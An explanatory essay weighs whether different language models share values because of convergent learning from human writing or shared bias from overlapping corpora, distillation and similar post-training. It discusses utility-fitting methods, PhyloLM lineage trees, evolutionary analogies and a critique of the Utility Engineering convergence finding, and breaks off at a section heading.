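# Why different language models have similar values: convergent formation or shared bias

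## Two explanations of why models have similar values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies in the United States, Europe and China build these models separately and offer assistants based on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies compete and keep much of their method secret, yet their assistants often give similar answers when researchers ask what they prefer or consider right. The cause of this similarity is disputed.

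Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave the Heinz dilemma to assistants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the dilemma, Heinz's wife will die without a drug that he cannot afford. The druggist charges an extreme markup, and Heinz has run out of lawful ways to get the drug. They asked each model to analyse whether he is justified in stealing it and, where necessary, pressed it for a clear choice. All eight models answered yes. Their reasons varied a little. GPT-5 put life above property, while Grok 4 cited the failure of institutions and the urgency of the need.

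Part of this unanimity comes from the wording, as Neuman and colleagues point out, since the story strongly encourages sympathy for Heinz. But wording can only influence a model that training has made responsive to it, and eight companies trained their models separately, so the agreement still needs explaining. One explanation is that human writing contains a common structure of values that any capable learner will find. The other is that the eight models share sources and methods, in which case we can learn about the industry from their agreement, but rather little about humanity.

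### How a developer makes a model

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a corpus of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code that can run to trillions of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody supplies a list of moral principles at this stage. The weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, and because people constantly write about what they want, fear and resent, much of what helps prediction concerns values.

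Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled point of view. Given the story of Heinz, it might continue with a student essay condemning the theft, an angry comment about drug prices, or the next question on an exam paper. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes a body of theory according to which a model acquires many possible personas in pretraining and adopts a particular one in conversation.

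Post-training, the later stages of training, makes one of these personas the usual one. The developer fine-tunes the base model on example answers. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Reinforcement learning pushes the model further in the same direction by rewarding outputs that meet some standard. The resulting assistant is polite and wary of causing harm, often qualifies its answers, and habitually writes "I". Developers document these stages unevenly, so Neuman and colleagues treat any attribution of a moral answer to a particular stage as tentative.

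### What elicited values are

Elicited values are the preferences or moral judgments that a researcher infers from a model's answers to a set of questions. A common method is forced choice, in which the researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and allows only one letter as a reply. Because a model may favour a letter or a position, the researcher repeats the question with the options swapped. Researchers often repeat it many times, so the raw result is a frequency, such as the model choosing one option over the other in 88 per cent of trials.

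From many such frequencies one can fit a utility to each outcome, a number such that higher numbers predict which outcome the model chooses. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use, the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

A model is equally likely to prefer either of two outcomes with equal utilities, and if the utilities differ by 2, it has about an 88 per cent chance of preferring the higher one. Value similarity is the measured agreement between two models, for instance the correlation between their utilities over the same outcomes. This measure doesn't show what caused the agreement.

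Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they can use the term without deciding whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. Neuman and colleagues similarly warn against treating the word "I" in a model's answers as evidence of inner experience, because conversational models learn to play a coherent speaker and the first person is part of that role.

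People disagree about how much more than this the term should mean. Ajayi and colleagues describe two extremes. Some people regard language models as "stochastic text generators with no evaluative core", and others hold that stable values emerge in them as they grow. Finding a utility function that fits a model's choices does not settle the matter, because whenever a model ranks a finite list of outcomes without contradiction, some set of numbers will reproduce the ranking. Ajayi and colleagues propose a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. If its ranking breaks down under such small changes, the ranking was a poor guide to the model's values.

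A model's stated preferences, which it gives when asked, also differ from its revealed preferences, which show in what it does. Wang and colleagues try to close this gap by making each model carry out the task it has chosen. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that a model's statements about itself may match its behaviour only because the model has general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Two models could then describe their values in the same way because both draw on the same stock description of an assistant.

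Forced choice can also make a model that ignores the question look neutral. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a student who marks the first option on every paper without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will appear perfectly balanced between the two positions. A model that always returns the same letter produces the same 50 per cent. Two models with the same letter habit would therefore appear to share a neutral attitude when neither had responded to the content. The paper adds that no way of asking recovers a model's one "true" value. Elicited values always belong to a model under particular conditions, so a comparison between models is only as reliable as its control of those conditions.

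### Convergent value formation

Convergent value formation is the explanation that capable models reach similar values because human data, or the world behind it, has a structure that any good learner finds. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how text continues. To do that for a quarrel, a court judgment or a letter of condolence, the model has to capture something about what people want and what they hold against one another. Storing every case separately would take enormous capacity and fail on new text, so a model does better by learning general patterns: people mostly want to live, they resent being cheated, and they blame deliberate harm more than accidents. If such patterns run through nearly all human writing, any large and varied sample will contain them, and two models trained on entirely different documents would learn the same ones.

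The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models converge on a common internal picture of the world as they improve. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reports that models' preferences also grow more alike as the models become more capable. It suggests that values may converge in the same way as representations of facts, but concedes that the result could also be called training data bias.

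A defender of this view can accept that post-training matters. A company that rewards helpful and harmless answers depends on the model already having some notion of help and harm. If every base model has acquired roughly the same notion, companies will produce models that behave in much the same way, even if their guidelines are worded differently. In the more ambitious version of this view, the source of these shared notions lies outside the text. Beings that depend on cooperation need something like promise-keeping, so people in most places praise it, and their writing reflects this.

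### Shared bias

The shared bias explanation is that models have similar values because of what they have in common as products. This can happen in three ways.

Models may have similar values because their training corpora overlap. Developers collect text from many of the same public places, and Neuman and colleagues think it reasonable to expect substantial overlap in the broad categories of text developers use. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built the test questions in *Knowing But Not Doing* from Reddit posts, and they caution that pretraining corpora often include Reddit text, so a model may have seen the material before. The same may be true of the Heinz dilemma. Psychologists have discussed it for decades, and the corpora presumably contain many copies of the stock arguments. Neuman and colleagues note that models may respond to famous dilemmas with well-rehearsed summaries instead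 of a fresh judgment. If the eight models learned from the same discussions of Heinz, their shared verdict mainly reflects those discussions.

Models also learn from the outputs of other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model learns the judgments in those outputs along with the useful skills. This can also happen unintentionally, when people post assistant-generated text on the web and developers collect it for later training data. One company's decisions about how its assistant should answer a moral question can therefore influence its competitors' models.

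The remaining route is similar assistant training. Developers are trying to make similar products for similar customers, and an assistant that recommends cruelty would hurt any developer's business. Their guidelines for acceptable answers are therefore likely to be similar, even if no text passes between them. The training method may also make models more alike. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that current preference training penalises diversity and rewards consensus answers. If so, it would narrow the range of replies whatever the guidelines contained.

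Shared bias is an attractive explanation because it requires no discovery about human nature. All three routes to shared bias are ordinary commercial practices, and they can reinforce one another. For example, a slant in one decade's web text can shape an assistant's answers, which then enter the next decade's training data.

### Independent samples or the same sample

Human data is a common cause of the models' similar values under both explanations. A model that favours Heinz got the materials for that answer from people, either directly or through another model. The explanations differ on whether the models came to resemble one another by each drawing its own sample of human data or by all drawing the same one.

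Opinion polls show why the difference matters. If eight polling firms each interview a thousand randomly chosen voters and all find the same party ahead, the agreement is good evidence about the electorate. If eight newspapers print the findings of a single poll, they agree perfectly and the last seven add nothing. Most real cases lie in between, and survey statistics has a formula for them. Suppose each model's values consist of what human data as a whole would support plus an error, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Then n models carry as much information as

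n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight models with unrelated errors count as eight. With ρ at 0.5 they count as fewer than two, and with ρ at 1 they count as one.

Nobody outside the companies can work out ρ for commercial models, because the published documentation does not allow a precise comparison of their corpora. Even the figure of eight is generous, because one of the systems in the Heinz comparison, from the search company Perplexity, combines an in-house model with access to outside models.

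Separate samples are also not enough if they come from the same skewed pool. Eight polls that reach only people with landline telephones may agree closely and all be wrong. Similarly, two developers could train on entirely different web pages, and their models might still agree because the web over-represents some languages, some decades and people who post online. That agreement would be evidence of a structure in web text. To support a claim about humanity, the samples have to differ in who wrote them and when, and preferably in language too. Assistant training complicates the comparison further because it happens after the sampling, and similar training could make models agree even if their samples differed.

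Different values may have different origins. A preference for saving a life over protecting property might come from regularities found in nearly all human writing, while a tendency to give balanced, heavily qualified answers might come from assistant training alone. Neuman and colleagues think the models' caution and politeness probably come from post-training and their ease with philosophical concepts from pretraining, but they call this an inference because nobody can separate the stages experimentally in commercial systems. A single answer may also have mixed origins. The answer that Heinz should steal the drug, for example, could rest on both a widespread view about life and property and a quite recent and local view about drug companies.

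The two explanations lead to different predictions about a model trained on very different data. Its corpus might come from another period or part of the world, with no pages in common with today's corpora and no assistant-generated text, and the people who post-train it would follow their own guidelines. If a given value results from convergent formation, a capable model of this kind should still show it, but if the value results from shared bias, the resemblance should fade. In the case of shared bias, a value that disappears once the corpora stop overlapping came from the texts, while one that is absent from base models and appears only in assistants came from post-training.

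Such a comparison has weaknesses. Changing the corpus but keeping the usual assistant training leaves one of the three routes open, so continued similarity would prove little. A difference can also mislead, since a model trained on too little text may differ from the others only because it learned badly. The different data must also still be human data in some sense, because convergent value formation makes no prediction about how a model trained only on weather records would respond to the Heinz dilemma.

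## Common descent and convergent evolution: what each explanation predicts

Two species that share a trait may have inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology, or evolved it separately under similar pressures, which is called convergent evolution. The shared bias explanation for language models' similar values is mostly a claim of homology, while convergent value formation is a claim of convergent evolution. Biologists' methods for distinguishing the two therefore partly apply to models.

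### How biologists tell them apart

Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have nearly the same outline. Sharks are fish, ichthyosaurs were marine reptiles, and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land. All of them had to swim fast without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow that, so each lineage evolved the shape independently.

A human arm, a bat's wing and a dolphin's flipper have very different functions, yet they contain the same bones in the same order: one upper bone, two lower bones, then the wrist and finger bones. Neither flying nor swimming requires this arrangement. All three animals inherited it from an early four-limbed vertebrate. A dolphin's flipper resembles a human arm because of common descent, but it resembles a shark's fin because of convergent evolution. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic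 Traits*, therefore require a claim of homology to name both the trait and the group. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs of four-limbed vertebrates, but not as wings.

Because resemblance alone can't show whether species inherited a trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, biologists first build a family tree from other evidence and then mark which species have the trait. If those species make up a single branch, one origin is the simplest explanation. If they are on distant branches and the species in between lack the trait, it probably arose more than once. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) uses this procedure to test language models, which must find a motif shared by several genetic sequences and then check on a tree that it appears in distinct lineages rather than in one recent branch.

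The tree has to be based on evidence other than the trait being explained, or the argument is circular. If we grouped animals by body shape, we would put dolphins with sharks and then conclude that dolphins inherited their shape from sharks. In *The common ancestry of life*, Koonin and Wolf raised a related objection to a formal test that seemed to show that all living things have a common ancestor. They argued that the result followed trivially from the similarity of the proteins used in the test.

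Eyes show both convergent evolution and common descent. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. McCune and Schimenti point out that the common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no such eye, and that the two kinds differ in structure and development. Camera eyes therefore evolved separately in the two groups. But both groups use a gene called *Pax6* to build them, and this gene is older than their common ancestor. Insects use it too. *Primer and interviews*, a review of how body form evolves, describes an experiment in which researchers activated the mouse version of the gene in fly larvae. This produced extra eye tissue in the wrong places, and the tissue was the compound type that flies normally have.

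Biologists call this deep homology: each lineage evolved the structure separately, using components inherited from a common ancestor. Biologists disagree about how much weight to give the shared components. *Origin of animal multicellularity* describes such genes as mere switches, and says that calling human and grasshopper heads homologous is like calling a vacuum cleaner and a light bulb homologous because identical switches turn them on. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* gives the more usual account, in which each lineage modified precursors it shared with the others, so the similar results were never fully independent.

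Traits with no function are better evidence of common descent than useful traits, which may have evolved separately wherever they were useful. This kind of convergence can hide the real lines of descent. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* describes how much weight Darwin gave to rudimentary organs for this reason, and its examples include the remnant of a pelvis in snakes and the muscles of the human outer ear. Snakes don't need a pelvis for walking, but they inherited it from ancestors with legs. Similarly, a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks at the wrong answers they share, because both could have reached the right answers independently.

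### Ancestry and selection among models

A language model's closest equivalent to a parent is the model whose weights it started from. Many developers publish their models' weights, and other people fine-tune them into new models that begin with everything the parent had learned. This descent is often documented. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a collection of 455 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Each model is explicitly linked to its relatives, in chains up to three steps deep.

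Models trained on the same corpus also share a form of ancestry, even if they started from different random weights. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had noticed that almost any large enough model, trained for long enough on the same dataset, "converges to the same point". On this view, the dataset determines behaviour, and the architecture and training settings hardly matter. The remark is informal, but if it is right, two companies with largely the same corpus will produce closely related models without ever exchanging weights. It implies nothing about companies whose corpora differ.

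Distillation transfers traits between model lineages, much as bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours. Assistant-generated text on the web has the same effect, but more diffusely.

The training objective acts as the selection pressure. If two models that share no training documents both came to treat breaking a promise as wrong, because this helps predict what people write in any archive, that would be convergent evolution in the full sense. Post-training fits the analogy less well. If raters at two companies separately reward cautious answers, a biologist would also call the resulting caution convergent. It still belongs under shared bias, because the pressure came from the companies' similar ideas of the product rather than from human data in general.

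For a model, the equivalent of a useless trait is a consistent answer to a question with no best answer, such as which of two equally pleasant colours to prefer. Customers don't care which colour a model picks and no moral reason applies, so agreement between models would suggest common sources. But pretraining also rewards a model for learning people's arbitrary habits. If most people favour blue, a model that favours blue has simply learned its data well. Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence of common sources when people disagree on the question.

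### Inferring a family tree from next tokens

Outsiders have no record of descent for most commercial models, so researchers have tried to infer it from outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) introduced a method based on population genetics, which describes a population by how often each variant of a gene occurs in it. The method treats a model as a population, the start of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant. For instance, after the word "I", one model may usually write "like" and another "prefer".

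They took the openings from recent collections of mathematical text and programming problems, and cut each one off somewhere between its 20th and 100th character. A good opening can be continued in several ways. "May the force be with" would be useless because every model continues it the same way. After some trials they settled on 128 openings and 32 attempts at each, or 4,096 short queries per model. When models had different token sets, and so divided words differently, they compared the first four characters of the continuation instead of the first token.

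If P₁(a|g) is the frequency with which the first model continues opening g with a, and P₂(a|g) is the same frequency for the second, the similarity of the two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

where each sum runs over all openings and all continuations. S is 1 if the frequencies are identical and 0 if the models never produce the same continuation. Take a single opening after which one model writes "like" and "prefer" equally often, while the other always writes "like". Then S is 0.5 / √0.5, or about 0.71. The distance between the models is −log S, here about 0.35. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree by repeatedly linking entries that are close to each other and far from the rest.

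Yax and colleagues tested the method on models derived from Mistral 7B, an open model, whose developers had disclosed how they were related. The mathematical openings recovered the true tree for five of these models, while the programming openings gave the right branching but the wrong root. When they applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, most of the known families formed clusters. However, the method mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different organisations. Each had trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so shared training text can evidently make models look related even when they have no common ancestor.

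Since the openings concern mathematics and code, a tree of this kind does not depend on the models' moral answers, and to that extent it meets the biologists' requirement of separate evidence. But the distances also predicted models' scores on standard tests, accounting for about half of the variation even in families that Yax and colleagues had left out when fitting the prediction. Two unrelated models may therefore appear related partly because they are about equally able. This makes it harder to use the tree to distinguish common descent from convergence, because the convergent explanation also predicts that able models will be alike.

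Similar outputs identify a model's close relatives more reliably than its distant ones. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the model whose single-token outputs were most similar to a given model's came from the same documented family in 59.5 per cent of cases, against 18.4 per cent by chance. But when the researchers divided all the models into 19 groups, the groups barely matched the families, partly because one family label was a catch-all for unrelated vendors. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also notes that PhyloLM's tree has no root, so it cannot show which model came from which. A test for convergence depends on the oldest branches of the tree, which output similarity recovers worst, so documented descent is better evidence where it exists.

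### The Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis

Even a clear case of convergence doesn't show how far convergence would extend. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, addresses this question in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post. Kulveit hypothesizes that different learners arrive at the same abstractions (concepts that replace many details with a few) when they learn in similar environments under similar selection pressures.

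Kulveit argues that every physical learner gains from compressing its data, because computation uses resources. Describing an apple atom by atom would take something like 10²⁵ quantities, but a learner that treats the apple as one object can often manage with its position, its momentum and a few others. Kulveit therefore expects very different minds to have concepts of objects and numbers. Other concepts depend on a more specific environment. Aliens would probably know arithmetic without studying Earth, but Kulveit would expect them to share our concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they had studied Earth or trained on human data.

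Convergence also depends on the learner. Kulveit points out that the shape sharks and dolphins share requires a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look entirely different. In Kulveit's example from machine learning, an ordinary image classifier labels most photographs as people would, but someone can alter a picture of an apple so slightly that a person barely notices, and the classifier will confidently label it a toaster. In work that Kulveit cites, Fort and others required a classifier to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Fooling it then took changes that people also understood, such as adding a dark outline and snow to make a cloud into a mountain. Both classifiers had learned from ordinary images, but only the second had concepts that stayed close to human ones when someone tried to fool it.

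Kulveit presents this as a weaker claim than the existence of natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that many different learners would find useful and so arrive at independently. Agreement among similar learners supports the weaker claim but does not establish the stronger one. For moral concepts, the difference could be large. A model's concept of goodness might match ours in nearly all ordinary cases but diverge from it when a powerful optimiser targets that concept, as happened with the concept of an apple. Kulveit does not claim to know which of the two claims describes present models.

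One commenter on the post found the distinction between convergent and natural abstractions unclear, because nearly every learner is under pressure to predict well and to use few resources. If a concept needs only those two pressures to form, little separates the two kinds. The objection seems right for such concepts, but the open question is whether the models' values are among them. The same commenter guessed that not all kinds of agents would find "good" as humans know it. Another suggested that it is convergent for social primates across their cultures, but perhaps not for intelligent insects living in colonies.

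Nearly all of today's large models are neural networks of related design that learned by predicting human text. Convergent value formation therefore has a modest and an ambitious version. In the modest version, models of this sort find the same values in any large and varied body of human writing, but might lose them under a different design or harsher training. In the ambitious version, the values persist under those changes too. Comparing models trained on two different corpora can support the modest version but can't establish the ambitious one.

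### Where the analogy fails

In biology, inheritance and environment are separate, since a dolphin inherits its genes but not the water it swims in. A language model, however, both inherits text and adapts to it. One workable rule is to count the same document in two corpora as common ancestry, and the same pattern in different documents as a common environment. It is unclear how the rule applies to translations, or to many textbooks that paraphrase one original.

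Ancestors also remain in the population. The PhyloLM sample includes both Mistral 7B and the models that other developers made from it, but the algorithm treats every model as a living species whose ancestors are extinct. Model lineages can also cross, a difficulty biologists know from genes that move between lineages. In a review of Kutschera's *From the scala naturae to the symbiogenetic and dynamic tree of life*, W. Ford Doolittle counts such crossing among the causes of evolution now gaining attention. Model lineages cross more freely than those of animals because a developer can learn from several competitors at once. With enough of this borrowing, a network represents descent better than a tree.

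Unlike natural selection, which has no plan, developers choose what to reward, and they can study one another's products first. Dog breeding is perhaps a closer parallel than life in the sea. Breeders who follow the same show standard will get similar dogs, and we can learn about the standard from what the dogs have in common.

Release date matters in a way that has no good biological equivalent. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues compared how 43 models from ten families represent features of grammar internally. Release date was the strongest predictor of similarity, followed by family, while architecture class mattered little. In *LLM DNA* (2025), a tree built from functional differences between models roughly followed their release order from 2023 to 2025, although the method did not use the dates. Neither study measured values. Models from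 the same period tend to share methods and recent web text, but they also tend to be about equally capable, so their resemblance is compatible with both explanations.

The most basic difference is that no language model has a wholly separate origin, because all learn from the writing of one species. Even two models trained on entirely different documents learn from authors who share a biology and, to some degree, a history. The eye is therefore probably a better analogy than the shark. Companies may have separately built assistants with similar values from notions of harm and fairness that every base model already contained. Whether the similarity is inherited or convergent would then depend on the level of description, as it does for the wings of birds and bats. The models would have inherited the notions from human writing, but each company would have separately developed the way its model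 applies them.

### Counting independent models

Hundreds of thousands of insect species have wings, but they count as one case of wing evolution because they inherited wings from one ancestor. Birds and bats add two more. Similarly, a survey of twenty language models may contain far fewer than twenty independent cases.

The earlier formula for the number of independent models comes from the variance of an average. Suppose that the error in each model's values has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average over n models has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ because of shared history, the variance of the average is

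σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average over m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the average over n correlated models gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 20 models at ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so the 20 models count as about 1.2 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.8 no number of models can count as more than 1.25 independent ones.

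Choosing less closely related models adds far more evidence than adding models from the same families. If there were four families of five models each, with a correlation of 0.8 within a family and 0.1 between families, all 20 models together would count as about 3.5 independent cases, and one model from each family would already count as 3.1. A single model with a different history can therefore add more evidence than a dozen more of the usual assistants.

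Estimating ρ is difficult because it covers only the correlation due to shared history. The measured similarity between two models' values can't be used as ρ, because they might correlate at 0.8 after learning the same thing from separate evidence. Using the measured figure would assume shared bias, while setting ρ to zero would assume convergence. An estimate has to come from evidence other than the models' answers, such as documented derivation or a known overlap between corpora.

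### Six predictions

Since ρ is unknown for most commercial models, it is more practical to look for cases where the two explanations predict different results. Some of these tests separate the explanations better than others. For instance, giving the same weights different post-training can show that post-training alters a value. But if the value stays the same, the cause may be a structure in all human data or only the texts those particular weights were trained on.

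Similarity can also appear to rise with capability because less capable models tend to answer more erratically, and random variation lowers the measured correlation. The measured correlation between two models is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of their answers, meaning the share of the variation that is not noise. If the true correlation is always 0.8, two weak models with reliabilities of 0.5 will show a correlation of 0.40, and two strong ones with reliabilities of 0.9 will show 0.72, even though the strong models' values are no more alike. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports that a similar doubt about what similarity scores mean led a Swiss group to re-examine the claim that models converge in their internal representations.

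Models could come to share a bias in several ways, and a test may address only one of them. For example, removing assistant-generated text from a training corpus would not remove any bias in the human-written text. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Test | Convergent value formation expects | Shared bias expects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no best answer | Models agree only as far as people do | Models agree on arbitrary answers even where people differ, and close relatives agree most |
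| Models trained on different corpora | Central values remain similar, provided the models are capable | Similarity falls as the corpora, teacher models and assistant training have less in common |
| The same weights with different post-training | Central values survive ordinary changes in post-training | Values change if assistant training caused the similarity, and persist if shared texts did |
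| Removal of assistant-generated text from the corpus | Similarity stays about the same | Similarity falls to the extent that models had learned values from one another's outputs |
| Comparison with human groups | Shared values match human value universals | Shared values match those of one group, such as the people who wrote most of the text or rated the answers |
| Rising capability, after correction for noise | Similarity continues to rise | Similarity stays level among models with equally close histories |

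## The finding that preferences grow more alike as models grow more capable

If values form convergently, models' values should grow more alike as the models become more capable. The most prominent evidence for this is *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. The finding does not establish the cause, and it is uncertain how much of the increase in similarity reflects a change in values and how much reflects better measurement.

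### Measuring utilities over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, each a short sentence about the world or the model's own situation. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10 per cent, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs. The model had to choose which of two outcomes it would prefer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair.

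The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes. They began with a random selection in which each outcome appeared twice, fitted provisional utilities, and then added pairs in batches, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had been compared few times so far.

To turn the answers into utilities they used a Thurstonian model, which differs a little from the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². In every comparison, the language model behaves as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and chose the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

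P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If both variances are 2, it is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The variances allow for outcomes that a model judges erratically.

GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its choice in 92.0 per cent of the pairs that were not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a hypothetical model that picks letters at random. So GPT-4o has something like a ranking of these outcomes, at least when asked in this way.

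The study covers 18 open and 5 proprietary models, all post-trained chat models. The comparison between models shows 21 models: eight Llama models from Meta, seven Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, three Gemma 2 models from Google and three models from OpenAI. It doesn't include Claude or Grok.

### Similarity rises with test scores

Each model now has a list of 500 average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of lists by cosine similarity, the same formula that PhyloLM applies to the frequencies of continuations. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. When the utilities in each list average zero, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation. The researchers then sorted the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Higher-scoring models had substantially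 more similar utilities, across model families.

The researchers also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score. For each outcome, they calculated the standard deviation of the five models' utilities, then averaged this over all outcomes. This average fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring groups share most of their members. The points on the graph therefore form a smoothed curve and are far from independent. Twenty-one models would make only four separate groups of five. The most capable models also come from few lineages. The six highest-scoring models in the comparison are three Llamas, two OpenAI models and one Qwen.

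### Why the result fits both explanations

Mazeika and colleagues think a shared factor makes the models' preferences more alike, probably "extensive pre-training on overlapping data". That would be shared bias, but they also draw a parallel with representations of facts, which points to convergent value formation. They compared finished chat models and varied neither the corpus nor the post-training, so their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations or rule out similar assistant training as the cause.

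"Utility Engineering" argues against the label "training data bias" because utilities have far more structure than a simple bias and can guide a model's decisions. This is a good reason to take the utilities seriously, but their structure is little evidence of where they came from, since a model that had learned all its values from one consistent author would also have well-ordered utilities.

A genuine rise in similarity would not settle whether the cause is convergent formation or shared bias either. The simplest version of the shared-bias explanation predicts that similarity stays level as capability grows, but if larger models absorb the common corpus more thoroughly, shared bias predicts a rise too. Two pupils who study the same textbook similarly give more similar answers as they master it, including on the points where the textbook is wrong. The relationship between capability and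 similarity could distinguish the two explanations only among models whose corpora barely overlap.

The study's political results fit shared bias better than convergent formation. The researchers fitted utilities to 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared the models with more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. A single left–right dimension accounted for 74.0 per cent of the variation, and most models were close together on the resulting map. Americans disagree about these proposals, so human data as a whole contains no obvious consensus for the models to learn. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast between models and people, because politicians are more divided than most groups and another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied their answers.

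Mazeika and colleagues also showed that they could change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from American census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's answers to about 10,000 questions. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political position moved away from the cluster. A fairly small amount of later training can therefore alter the similarity between models, whatever pretraining contributes to it.

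### How noise could produce the same trend

Unreliable answers from weak models can make similarity appear to rise with capability. If the errors of different models are unrelated, they leave the covariance between two models unchanged on average but increase the variance of each. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.8 for every pair, the observed correlation would be 0.24 for two weak models with reliabilities of 0.3, 0.76 for two strong models with reliabilities of 0.95, and 0.43 for one of each.

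The spread between neighbouring models has the same weakness. If we scale each model's utilities to a variance of 1, the standard deviation within a group is roughly √(1 − r), where r is the observed correlation. In this example it would fall from 0.87 among the weak models to 0.49 among the strong ones.

The study's data show that weaker models are less consistent. In the first version of the paper, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.80 with how firmly a model chose between outcomes, and −0.79 with the logarithm of how often its preferences formed cycles, in which it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that handles the format badly will probably get both a low test score and muddled utilities.

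Models' tendency to favor one answer letter adds to the difficulty. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in either order. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably conclude that always answering "A" was its way of expressing indifference. But a weak model may do the same because it hasn't understood the question, and differences between its fitted utilities would then be mostly error.

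Chance variation between repeated answers is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Each outcome appears in about 36 of the 8,965 pairs, which gives roughly 717 answers per outcome. If those answers are independent, a frequency near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. For this error alone to push reliability down to 0.3, the model's true frequencies would have to vary by only about 1.2 points from one outcome to another. That might be true of a model that is indifferent to nearly everything, but probably not of most models.

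Repetition doesn't help, however, if a model's answers depend on the wording. A small model might reliably prefer the kayak under one phrasing and the horse under another. The researchers tested for this by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the question, changing the option labels and inserting the choices into long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but the researchers report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are among the better models in the comparison, while the objection concerns the weak ones.

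The paper therefore does not rule out noise as an explanation of the trend. Ruling it out would require two sets of utilities for every model, fitted to different wordings. The correlation between a model's two sets would estimate its reliability, r. The observed similarity between two models could then be corrected for noise by dividing it by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Mazeika and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could try this.

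Unrelated errors make models look less alike than they are, so the high similarity among capable models is real for this way of asking and still needs an explanation. It is less clear that the weaker models have different values, since they may have had much the same ones all along, expressed too faintly for the method to detect.

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the utility a model assigns to an outcome depends on what the model already assumes about the world. A model that assumes cancer has been cured may assign low utility to the statement that it has, even if it places a high value on a cure. The researchers saw little sign of this distortion in practice, but they say that giving all models the same starting assumptions would strengthen comparisons, especially of convergence.

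### Five ways of asking

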